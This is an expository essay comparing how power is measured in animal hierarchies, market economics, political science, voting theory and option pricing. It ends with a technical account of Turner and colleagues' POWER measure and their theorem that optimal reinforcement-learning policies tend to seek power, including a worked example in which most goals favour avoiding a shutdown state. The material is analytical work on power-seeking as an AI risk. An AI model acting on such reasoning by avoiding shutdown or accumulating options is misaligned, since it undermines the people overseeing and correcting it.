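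Ranks don't show how often the higher-ranking animal wins. If A, B, C and D each won six out of ten contests against every animal ranked below them, the ranks would still be 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the scores would be 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. Researchers measure this difference by *steepness*, the slope of the line that best fits the scores against the ranks. It is 0.74 for the group in the table and 0.2 for the more even group. If the higher-ranking animal always won, the steepness would be 1.

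An animal's rank can be unrelated to its fighting ability. In many species whose females live in stable groups, such as spotted hyenas and several macaques, mothers help their daughters inherit their rank. A young daughter of a high-ranking mother can outrank a larger adult because she has relatives who will back her, so her rank is a better measure of her family's support than of her own strength.

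### Leverage

Rebecca Lewis (2002) argued in *Beyond Dominance* that dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, is only one kind of power in animal societies. Another kind, leverage, is the influence an animal has because it holds something that others can't take by force. Lewis's main example is a female with eggs ready to fertilize. In many species, a male can steal her food but can't fertilize her eggs unless she cooperates, so he may give up the food or groom her to persuade her.

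An experiment on wild vervet monkeys in South Africa shows how leverage differs from rank. In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers in wild vervet monkeys*, Fruteau and colleagues (2009) made one low-ranking female in a group the only monkey who could give the others access to a container of food. The others began to groom her more, relative to how much she groomed them. When a second low-ranking female could also provide food, the first received less grooming because the others now had an alternative, even though she was no weaker than before.

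Leverage has no standard measure comparable to David's score. Researchers infer it from what others give up or do for the animal that has it, and a tally of wins and losses could easily miss it.

### How closely rank follows reproduction

Among social mammals, high-ranking females leave more descendants, as they should if rank and fitness measured the same thing, but the association is weak. *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 results from 187 studies of 86 species, using a rescaled correlation that can exceed 1. The average was between .22 and .27 by one statistical method and between .26 and .30 by the other. At such low values the rescaled correlation is almost the same as an ordinary one, so rank and reproduction share between 5 and 9 percent of their variance. Single results ranged from −.89 to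 1.33.

| What the studies measured | Results | Association with rank (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first reproduction | 23 | .32 to .43 |
| Lifetime reproductive success | 34 | .27 to .40 |
| Interval between births | 46 | .25 to .37 |
| Production of infants | 198 | .21 to .33 |
| Survival of the adult female | 30 | .18 to .31 |
| Survival of infants | 113 | .14 to .25 |

Positive figures mean that higher-ranking females did better, for instance by breeding earlier or at shorter intervals.

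The association between female rank and fitness differed greatly between breeding systems. In cooperative breeders, such as meerkats, usually only the dominant female breeds and the others help to raise her young. The average association in these species was .58, or about 27 percent of variance. It was .25 in species where several females in a stable group breed, such as baboons. Being the top female brings a much larger fitness advantage in meerkats than in baboons, so the same rank doesn't indicate the same level of fitness in both.

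The average may also be too high. Shivani and colleagues estimate that clearly positive or negative results (p below .05) were about four times as likely to appear in the literature as results with p above .50. Small studies reported larger benefits of rank. Results also depended on how researchers assigned rank. Studies that used aggressive encounters gave averages of .22 to .26, while studies that used age, size or a similar stand-in gave .43 to .55. Larger and older females often breed more regardless of rank, so using stand-ins probably accounts for some of the difference. The 37 results based on stand-ins also came from cooperative breeders or groups of mothers and daughters, where we might expect a stronger association.

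*Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (2012), an earlier meta-analysis by Majolo, Schino and colleagues, covered both sexes and drew on 94 studies of 25 species. Dominant males fathered more young and mated more often. Dominant females had more infants that survived their first year, but they were not significantly better fed, and they were no more fertile once the analysis allowed for kinship between species. Infant survival was the clearest benefit for females here but, oddly, the weakest of the six in Shivani and colleagues' larger sample of mammals.

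These studies test whether dominant animals do better than others in their group. Researchers generally use a hierarchy's steepness, meaning how consistently dominant animals win, to represent differences in power. *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates* (Huang, Arlet and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether dominant animals do better by a wider margin in groups with steeper hierarchies. It collected 153 results from 64 groups of 27 species and compared each group's steepness with how strongly rank predicted births, infant survival, mating or feeding.

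The study calculated steepness in four ways and used both scores and ranks, which made eight statistical models. Steepness did not significantly improve the predictions in any of them (the lowest p-value was .08). Restricting the analysis to groups with a clearly linear order made no difference. The data came largely from macaques, and most of the results concerned mating and feeding rather than births or survival, so steepness could still have an effect in other species or on other outcomes. Still, steepness and unequal benefits are two of the main things primatologists mean by a strong hierarchy, and they were close to unrelated in these data.

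### Lizards with no fittest type

Noisy data can weaken the correlation between fighting ability and fitness, but in male side-blotched lizards in California the two would diverge even with better data. The males come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males are the most aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look and behave like females, so they can slip into other males' territories and mate there.

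Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996), in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, found that each type of male does well against one rival type and badly against the other. Orange males take females from blue males by force. Yellow males sneak past orange males, who have too much territory to watch. Blue males guard their mates too closely for yellow males to succeed. The table illustrates this pattern with invented numbers of young per male.

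| | When most males are orange | When most males are blue | When most males are yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orange male | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| A blue male | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| A yellow male | 15 | 7 | 10 |

When most males are blue, orange males leave the most young and become common. Yellow males then have an advantage, and once they are common, blue males do best again. Sinervo and Lively built a model from field estimates that predicted this cycle, and over six years the proportions of the three types rose and fell as predicted.

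Biologists can still say which type is fittest in a given year, but no fixed number can represent each type's fitness, because orange would need a higher number than blue, blue a higher number than yellow, and yellow a higher number than orange. Fighting ability is not circular in this way, and orange males rank highest every year. Yet when most males are orange, the yellow males, which avoid fighting, leave the most young. UC Santa Cruz's course text *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)* therefore uses separate tables for this game, a "play-off" matrix for the males' behaviour and a "pay-off" matrix for their fitness.

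### One construct or several

Contest theory connects some of these measures by more than correlation. This is the best argument that biology has a single construct here, but the theory treats fighting ability and fitness as different things. It measures both what an animal loses by fighting and what it gains by winning in fitness, so a biologist can calculate when a stronger animal should persist and when it should leave. If fighting ability and fitness were the same thing, the theory couldn't explain why a strong animal ever gives up. The connection is closer to Perrin's physics than to a conversion table for hardness, but Perrin's equations also contained the mass of a grain and the temperature of the water, and nobody concluded that these were the same quantity as Avogadro's number.

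So biology has several constructs of power, and they often affect one another. Fighting ability can help an animal gain rank, and so can having a high-ranking mother. Higher rank usually leads to somewhat more offspring, and leverage can benefit a low-ranking animal with little fighting ability. Biologists treat fitness differently, as the end that the others serve.

Anyone who cites organisms as evidence that agents gather power therefore has to say which kind of power they mean. Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, so it favours fighting for rank only when the offspring gained through higher rank outnumber those lost through fighting. In some years, it favours the male lizards that don't fight at all.

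## What is measured when a firm is called powerful?

Economists say a firm has market power if it can profitably keep its price above its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A firm without market power loses its customers to rivals as soon as it raises its price above that level. Outsiders can rarely observe marginal cost, so competition authorities often look at the firm's market share instead.

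People who call a company powerful may mean that it has power over its customers, or that it gets the laws it wants. Some shareholders also have more power than others over what the company does.

### Shares, concentration and margins

A firm's *market share* is its sales divided by the sales of all firms in the market. Some economists treat a growing share much as biologists treat a type of animal that is becoming more common.

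The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) describes the whole market. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. According to *Market Definition* (2024), a market counts as highly concentrated in American merger cases if its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 until 2023, so it is a convention.

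The *Lerner index* is the price minus the marginal cost, divided by the price. It is 0 when the price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes a negligible part of the price. Many economists prefer the *markup*, which is the price divided by marginal cost. Either measure can be calculated from the other. A firm that charges 4 for something with a marginal cost of 3 has a Lerner index of 0.25 and a markup of 1.33, which means its price is 33 percent above marginal cost.

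Share and HHI both depend on how the market is defined. The only cinema in a town may still compete with television. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) quotes a working paper in which Lanier Benkard and two co-authors used narrow product markets. They classed 42.2 percent of their industries as highly concentrated, more than earlier studies had, but found that concentration had been falling since 1994. When they combined the markets into broad sectors, they found that it had been rising.

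Both trends can be real. Suppose two towns of equal size each have one efficient bakery with 60 percent of sales and four small ones with 10 percent each. The HHI is 4,000 in each town and 2,000 for the two towns combined. Each efficient bakery then opens a branch in the other town, and each town now has two bakeries with 40 percent of sales each and four with 5 percent each. The HHI falls to 3,300 in each town, but the combined HHI rises to 3,250. Benkard and his co-authors explain the trends in a similar way, with efficient firms entering each other's home markets.

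The Lerner index needs no market boundary, but it can be high for a firm that loses money. A software company may spend heavily to write a program and almost nothing on each copy, so its index is close to 1 even if it never recovers the development cost. The index also covers only power over customers. The sole employer in a town may sell its product at a competitive price and still pay its workers very little. None of these measures includes a firm's options, such as the option to wait before building a factory.

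### Deriving the margin from the share

Economists can derive the Lerner index from market share in a model of competition that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed in 1838. In this model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price then settles where customers buy everything the firms have produced.

Let firm *i* produce qᵢ units at marginal cost cᵢ, let Q be the output of all firms, and let P be the price. If the firm makes one more unit, it receives P for that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. With P′ for the change in price per extra unit (a negative number), the firm stops expanding when

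P + qᵢP′ = cᵢ

Rearranging and dividing by P gives

(P − cᵢ)/P = (qᵢ/Q) × (−QP′/P)

The left-hand side is the firm's Lerner index, Lᵢ, and qᵢ/Q is its market share, sᵢ. The last factor is 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales in the market fall when the price rises by 1 percent. So

Lᵢ = sᵢ/ε

If two equal firms face an elasticity ε of 2, each has a Lerner index of 0.5/2, or 0.25. The average Lerner index across all firms, weighted by market share, is the sum of the squared shares divided by ε. With shares written as fractions, that sum is the HHI, so the average is HHI/ε, which is also 0.25 here.

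Here, as in Perrin's case, a theory connects one measure to another. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) accepts the HHI as a good measure when firms compete as in Cournot's model and the market's boundary is stable. But the elasticity ε, unlike Avogadro's number, changes from one market to the next. A monopolist that faces an elasticity of 5 has a Lerner index of 0.2, lower than that of either firm in the example above.

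### Equal shares and no margin

In 1883 another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, objected that firms usually choose prices. Suppose two firms, each with a marginal cost of 3, sell an identical product, and everyone buys from whichever is cheaper. At a price of 4 each firm sells to half the market. Either could cut its price to 3.99, take all the customers and nearly double its profit. The other would then undercut it, and the cuts would continue until the price reached 3. Each firm would still have half the market, so the HHI would still be 5,000, but the Lerner index would be 0.

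The low-ranking vervet monkey similarly received less grooming once a second monkey could also provide food. In both cases, power depended on whether others had an alternative and had little to do with size.

Bertrand's result requires that each firm could supply the whole market, that customers notice small differences in price, and that the firms don't collude. Few real markets meet all three conditions, so most margins probably lie between the two models' predictions. But you can't tell from market shares alone which model is closer.

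Next, suppose one of the price-cutting firms can make the product for 9 and the other for 10. The cheaper producer charges just under 10 and sells to everybody. The market is then as concentrated as possible, but the firm's margin is small.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms choosing quantities, elasticity 2 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Two equal firms competing on price | 50% | 5,000 | 0 |
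| Two firms competing on price, with costs of 9 and 10 | 100% | 10,000 | just under 0.1 |
| One firm, elasticity 5 | 100% | 10,000 | 0.2 |

De Loecker and colleagues refer readers to Chad Syverson's *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (2019) for the general case against treating concentration as a measure of market power. Syverson's main argument is that concentration is an outcome of competition. It can rise because firms have stopped competing or because they compete so hard that only the most efficient survive, and the concentration figure alone doesn't show which. An economic brief from the Richmond Fed adds that in many industries the number of competitors gradually falls as the industry matures, without any anticompetitive behavior.

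### Did American markups rise?

If concentration is unreliable, one can try to estimate the markup itself. De Loecker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first takes margins directly from company accounts, but accounts show average cost, which can differ greatly from marginal cost. The second estimates how customers respond to prices and then assumes a model of competition, which requires detailed data on each product. The third, the production approach, uses only a firm's accounts and the assumption that the firm minimizes its costs. They chose the third so that they could cover the whole American economy.

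The production approach needs one input that the firm can adjust freely, such as materials. Let S be what the firm spends on it. Let θ be the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of it. At the margin a dollar of the input yields 1/c units of output, because c is the cost of one more unit. It follows that θ equals S/(cQ). If we multiply this by the firm's sales, PQ, and divide by S, only the markup is left:

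P/c = θ × (sales / S)

For example, a firm with sales of 100, spending of 70 and a θ of 0.85 has a markup of 1.21.

De Loecker and colleagues applied this to the accounts of publicly traded American firms from 1955 to 2016, using the "cost of goods sold" as the adjustable input. The average markup was roughly stable until 1980, then rose from 21 percent above marginal cost to 61 percent, or from 0.17 to 0.38 in Lerner's terms. The median firm's markup did not change. The increase came from a minority of firms whose markups rose steeply, and from a shift of sales towards firms with high markups. De Loecker and colleagues also calculated profits after all costs, to see whether firms were merely recovering higher overheads. Overheads grew from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, but average profits still rose from about 1 to 8 percent of sales.

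One objection concerns how θ is estimated. Accounts record a firm's revenue but not how many units it made. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues) shows that if researchers use revenue in place of output to estimate θ, the result contains no information about the markup. In the basic case, a firm that maximizes profit buys an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in exactly one dollar of revenue. A 1 percent increase in spending therefore raises revenue by S/sales percent. Multiplying that by sales/S, as the formula requires, gives 1 for every firm, however large its true markup.

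De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026) argue more hopefully, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*, that financial data can still show trends in markups over time and differences between firms. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that finding the average level does require data on prices. If they are right, the 61 percent figure is doubtful, but the rise could still be real.

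Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) question the rise in a comment with the same title as the original article. They found an undisclosed step in the article's code that left out 27 percent of the available observations. It dropped a firm from any year in which the database had no figure for either its capital or its selling and administrative expenses. American accounting rules don't require firms to report those expenses as a separate item, and Ford, Citigroup and Delta Air Lines have not consistently done so.

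When Benkard and colleagues put the missing firms back, the average markup rose slowly until 2008 and then steeply, to about the same level in 2016. But nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance, where the database counts the interest a firm receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as a cost. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35, or from 0.23 to 0.26 on the Lerner index. Existing firms' markups fell on average, although sales still shifted towards firms with high markups.

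In *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, the economics blogger himaginary (2025) quotes the original authors' reply. They blame a group of small pharmaceutical firms that report costs but negligible sales, and say that their own results hold for other samples. Benkard and colleagues answer that removing the whole pharmaceutical industry makes little difference, and that the original authors removed only the industry's low markups and kept the high ones. Based on what both sides have published, Benkard and colleagues' case seems stronger.

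The critics haven't shown that market power stayed the same everywhere. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2022) estimates demand for more than 100 categories of consumer product from actual prices and quantities, which avoids the problems with company accounts. It finds that markups rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019, and attributes the change to falling marginal costs. Nathan Miller co-wrote both this study and the critical comment. In *Rising Market Power*, published in Network Law Review, he reviews studies of single industries and concludes that most change over decades has come from technology.

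Economists still disagree about whether competition has declined in the United States. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, argue that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers doesn't show a widespread decline and that many of the trends probably reflect competition. A critic in The Sling objects that the way they assessed evidence could never have led them to find rising concentration. Writing in ProMarket, Baker and Scott Morton defend their earlier conclusion that market power has grown for decades, arguing that studies with different weaknesses all supported it.

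Salmon and Cartwright made the same argument from coincidence for the existence of molecules, but it is weaker here because Perrin's methods led to nearly the same number, while these agree at best on a direction. Two groups that use the same method on the same database get average markups of 35 and 61 percent above cost, depending on which firms they include. Anyone who cites American markups as evidence that firms accumulate power relies on the disputed part of this research. Both sides accept that sales moved towards firms that already had high markups, but this could happen without any firm gaining more power over its customers.

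### Changing what somebody else does

Political scientists needed a definition of power that would cover people who don't sell anything, such as presidents and policemen. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted without A. By this definition, a policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

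Dahl turned this into a number, M (for the German *Macht*):

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something, and p₂ is the probability that B acts that way if A doesn't. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, so Dahl's power over Jones in this matter is 0.98. M can also be negative. A father has negative power over his son, if we want to call it power, when asking him to mow the lawn reliably makes him go swimming instead.

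Dahl separates the amount of A's power (M) from the resources A can draw on and from what A does with them. A president's right to appoint judges is a resource, and promising a judgeship to a senator is a way of using it. Strictly speaking, we can compare power by comparing resources only if we can infer from the resources how others will respond.

Dahl also did not think that M would rank everyone on a single scale. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He believed that the question of whether he or the police had more power had no answer, because no valid method combines the number of people affected, the kind of action and the change in probability. He also expected that researchers would have to replace his definition with practical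 substitutes that differed in important ways. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares his formula with several rivals, including one that defines influence as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

For firms, the usual substitute for M is the amount they spend on lobbying, which American law requires them to disclose. To find a firm's M, we would need to know how likely a bill was to pass if the firm lobbied for it and how likely if it didn't. We can't get either probability from spending. A company can spend a million dollars on a bill that has no chance, while one whose factory supports a whole district may need to spend nothing, because the district's representative already worries that the factory will close.

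Firms can also get what they want without having any power over the outcome. *Power and luck* (2012) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose one firm has a 90 percent chance of getting the law it wants and can raise this to 95 percent by lobbying, while another can raise its chance from 10 to 50 percent. A count of favourable laws would wrongly rank the first firm as more powerful because it gets its way far more often, even though the second firm's lobbying has eight times the effect.

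### What firms do after they merge

The American lawyer Louis Brandeis suggested in 1914 that firms with market power would also try to gain political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* (2024) by following firms through mergers, which change concentration suddenly. They matched companies registered with the American securities regulator to records of federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They treated merging firms as a single unit both before and after the merger, so combining their budgets could not by itself produce an increase.

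The study uses two designs. The first compares political spending before and after each merger, allowing for slow-moving differences between firms. It assumes that, after this adjustment, the timing of a merger is unrelated to what the firm could gain from political spending. The second uses merger waves that occur across the whole economy. It compares firms that were more or less exposed to a wave because of characteristics they had beforehand.

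Lobbying spending rose after mergers in both designs. The average merger was associated with an extra $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spent. Firms were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team; only 8 percent had lobbied at the start of the period. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

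Cowgill and colleagues considered two other explanations. Firms might have lobbied to get their mergers approved, but their lobbying spending didn't rise much before the mergers. Merged firms might have faced more hostility from politicians, but a measure of political risk based on what executives discuss with investors didn't increase.

Their theoretical model suggests why merged firms would lobby more. Two firms with a marginal cost of 1 face the demand P = A + R − Q, where R is the boost from a favourable regulation, such as a tariff on foreign rivals. If A is 4 and lobbying raises R from 0 to 1, the firms' joint profit under Cournot competition rises from 2 to 3.56, a gain of 1.56. The merged firm's profit rises from 2.25 to 4, a gain of 1.75. Competing firms would pass more of the benefit on to customers, so the merged firm has more reason to lobby for the regulation.

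In this model, the merged firm spends more because it has more to gain, not because the regulator has become easier to persuade. Similarly, the starving animal fought for longer although it was the weaker fighter. The extra spending buys a more favourable regulation in the model, but the data don't show whether this happened, because they record only what firms spent. The study also uses mergers as a proxy for an increase in market power, which it doesn't measure directly. It therefore supports Brandeis's claim that such firms *try* to gain political power, but leaves open whether they succeed.

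Size could also account for part of the result. The association was stronger when the merging firms were larger, and a bigger company may lobby more whatever its margins are. But the association was also stronger when the firms belonged to the same industry. This counts in favour of Brandeis, because a merger across industries creates a larger firm without making either market more concentrated. However, Cowgill and colleagues cite Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani (2023), who compared whole industries and found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying spending. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* calls the merger findings intriguing but preliminary.

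### Fifty votes, forty-nine votes and one vote

Votes are easier to study than lobbying, because the voting rules show what difference each voter could make. Suppose a company has three shareholders. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can pass a proposal with either B's or C's support. B and C together have only 50 votes, so they can't pass one without A. B's 49 votes therefore give it no more power over the result than C's single vote gives C.

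Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the best-known index of voting power in 1954. In their model, the shareholders declare their support one after another, in random order. The shareholder whose votes bring the total to at least 51 is the pivot, and the *Shapley-Shubik index* is each shareholder's probability of being the pivot. Three shareholders can declare in six orders. A is the pivot in the four orders where A comes second or third. B is the pivot only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 for each of the others.

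*Market Definition* applies this index to the firms in a merger case to measure how much each contributes to pushing a market over the HHI threshold. In its example, two firms have the same index even though one has twice the other's market share.

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, ignores the order. Three groups can pass a proposal: A with B, A with C, and all three shareholders together. A member is critical to a group if the group could not pass the proposal without that member. A is critical to all three groups, B only to the first and C only to the second. Dividing each shareholder's count by the total of five gives a normalized index of 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

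So A has four times B's power by one index and three times by the other. In *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998), Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argue that the two indices measure different things, so neither is a mistaken version of the other.

Banzhaf's approach measures influence over the outcome. It suits voters who care about whether the proposal passes, such as shareholders deciding whether to close a factory, because the result applies to all of them however they voted. The measure of this influence is the index before normalization, which is the fraction of the others' possible combinations of votes in which a shareholder is critical. It is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each of the others. It also equals Dahl's M if the others vote by tossing a coin. If B votes yes, the proposal passes whenever A votes yes, with probability 1/2. If B votes no, it passes only when A and C both vote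 yes, with probability 1/4. The difference is B's M, 1/4.

Felsenthal and Machover interpret Shapley and Shubik's index as an estimate of a voter's share of a prize. It suits voters who want to be on the winning side because the winners divide something among themselves. Whether a group forms then depends on bargaining over the shares, and a larger share for one voter leaves less for the rest. If the winning shareholders had $6 million to divide, A's expected share under the index would be $4 million and the others would expect $1 million each.

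If the company changes its rules so that a proposal needs all 100 votes, each shareholder can block any proposal, and each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. B's expected share of the $6 million doubles to $2 million. But B's influence over the outcome is still 1/4, because B's vote decides the matter only when A and C have both voted yes. B has therefore become more powerful if power means expected share of the money, but not if it means influence over the outcome.

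## What do option value and formal POWER measure?

*Option value* is the extra expected value of keeping a choice open rather than committing now. Market shares and profit margins don't record the choices a firm still has. Suppose a firm can spend 100 now on a project that will be worth either 150 or 70 next year, with equal chances. The project is worth 110 on average, so investing now gains 10 (ignoring interest). If the firm can instead wait a year, learn the project's value and still invest for 100, it will gain 50 in the good case and keep its money in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth half of 50, or 25, and the option value is the difference between 25 and 10, which is 15.

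Option value comes from uncertainty. If the project will be worth either 190 or 30, the average is still 110, but waiting is worth 45 and the option value rises to 35. If it will be worth either 120 or 100, waiting is worth 10, the same as investing now, so the option value is zero. The decision must also be hard to reverse, because a firm that could sell the finished project for 100 in the bad case would lose nothing by building at once. Finally, the opportunity must last, because waiting is worth nothing if a rival would take the building site in the meantime.

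Economists first worked this out for public projects. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if land can never be restored once developed, and better information will arrive later, even a planner who doesn't mind risk should develop less of it than the average figures suggest. In the same year Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain figures with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat a chance to invest like a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost. In the first example the full cost is 100 plus 25, which is more than the 110 the firm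 can expect.

Option value measures only what a firm gains from being able to decide later, so a firm can have a great deal of power and no option value. For example, if a project is certain to be worth 200 and the firm can make a profit of 100 from it whenever it likes, the firm gains nothing by waiting.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a dish

David Kreps (1979) described the preference for keeping options open more generally in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He imagined someone who chooses a menu now and a dish later. She may prefer a menu with both fish and chicken to a menu with only one of them, because she doesn't yet know which she will want.

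Kreps assumed that extra dishes never make a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding chicken to a menu is worthless, adding it to a longer menu that includes all the same dishes is worthless too. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she valued each menu by the formula

U(menu) = Σ (over moods) of the best u(dish, mood) on the menu

Suppose she could be in either of two moods. In the first, fish is worth 10 to her and chicken 4. In the second, fish is worth 2 and chicken 8. A menu with only fish is worth 10 + 2 = 12, and a menu with only chicken is worth 4 + 8 = 12. A menu with both is worth 10 + 8 = 18, because she can choose the better dish in either mood.

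She chooses "as if" she expected certain moods. But many different lists of moods can fit the same preferences, so we can't tell from her choices among menus which moods she expects. The formula also measures how much *she* values flexibility, and someone with firmer tastes would value the same menu differently.

### States, rewards and patience

The best-known measure of power for AI agents has the same structure as Kreps's formula, with goals in place of moods and possible futures in place of dishes. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

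Researchers describe the program's environment as a set of *states*, such as the cells of a maze. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a score. For example, scoring the maze's exit 1 and every other cell 0 represents the goal of being at the exit.

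The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents patience. A reward *t* steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its value. With γ at 0.1, a reward two steps away keeps 1 percent.

If we know the reward function R and the discount rate γ, we can calculate the *optimal value* of a state s, written V*ᴿ(s,γ). This is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the best policy for R.

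### From average value to POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can do at one goal, so they start by averaging it over many reward functions. They found two faults in this average. First, it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Second, it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which means giving future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9, to 100 when γ is 0.99 and to 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

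They therefore adjusted the average and called the result POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*ᴿ(s,γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The weights on the remaining steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction at the front scales that total to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward the agent can get per future step if it does its best at whichever goal it turns out to have.

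In the simplest case the agent can step to any of *k* end states and stay there for good. Suppose we draw the reward of each state independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the highest of *k* draws. All *k* draws fall below a number x with probability xᵏ, and the average of the highest is

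∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

POWER is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

This result connects POWER to option value. An agent that had to pick an end state before learning its goal would get 1/2 on average, however many end states there were. Choosing afterwards adds 1/6 with two end states and 1/4 with three. The firm's calculation is the same, except that the firm is uncertain about the world, while here the agent's goal varies.

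An agent stuck forever in a single state has no choices, yet its POWER is 1/2. A score of zero means only that all future rewards are zero. If rewards run from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the scores for one and two end states become 1.5 and 1.67, so the second is 11 percent higher than the first rather than 33 percent. POWER is on an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, so it makes no sense to call one situation twice as powerful as another.

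### How patience and goals change the score

POWER also depends on the discount rate. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back. With uniform rewards its POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

A very impatient agent scores close to 2/3 because it cares only about the next step, when it can be in either state. A very patient agent scores about 0.58 because, even if it prefers the neighbouring state, it can spend only half its time there.

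The discount rate γ, which reflects how patient the agent is, can change which of two positions has more POWER. Suppose one position is a single step from two end states, while another leads through a corridor to three. The first has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate. The second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, because the agent spends its first step in the corridor whatever its goal. The second has less POWER than the first when γ is below 2/3 and more when γ is above 2/3.

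The distribution of rewards matters at least as much. The table gives POWER for one, two, three and ten end states, each one step away, under three reward distributions.

| End states | Independent, uniform from 0 to 1 | Independent, 1 with a chance of 1 in 100, otherwise 0 | Uniform, but the same in every end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.50 |
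| 10 | 0.91 | 0.096 | 0.50 |

In the second column, most goals are easy to satisfy fairly well, so extra options soon add little. In the third column, most end states are useless for any given goal, so doubling the options nearly doubles the score. In the last column, every end state is equally good, so more of them add nothing. If a researcher considers only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

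### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Any state can rank highest under some distribution, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare states without choosing a distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent is one step from each of three end states: shutdown and two places in a room. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways, each representing a different goal. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the assignments and a place in the room gets it in the other four, so entering the room is best for four of the six goals. If the room had nine places and the ten rewards were all different, entering it would be best for nine-tenths of the assignments.

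The general theorem compares two states by the futures an agent can reach from each, where a future records how often and when the agent visits every state. Suppose the futures available from the first state include a copy of all those available from the second, once we swap the labels of some pairs of states. Then, for any distribution of bounded rewards and any discount rate, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the ways to rearrange that distribution across states.

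The proof pairs reward distributions. If a distribution gives the smaller set of futures more POWER, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a distribution that gives the larger set more. Each distribution produces a different one after the swap, so at least as many distributions favour the larger set as the smaller. A similar argument shows that the action leading to more options tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can't reach either set of futures by another action.

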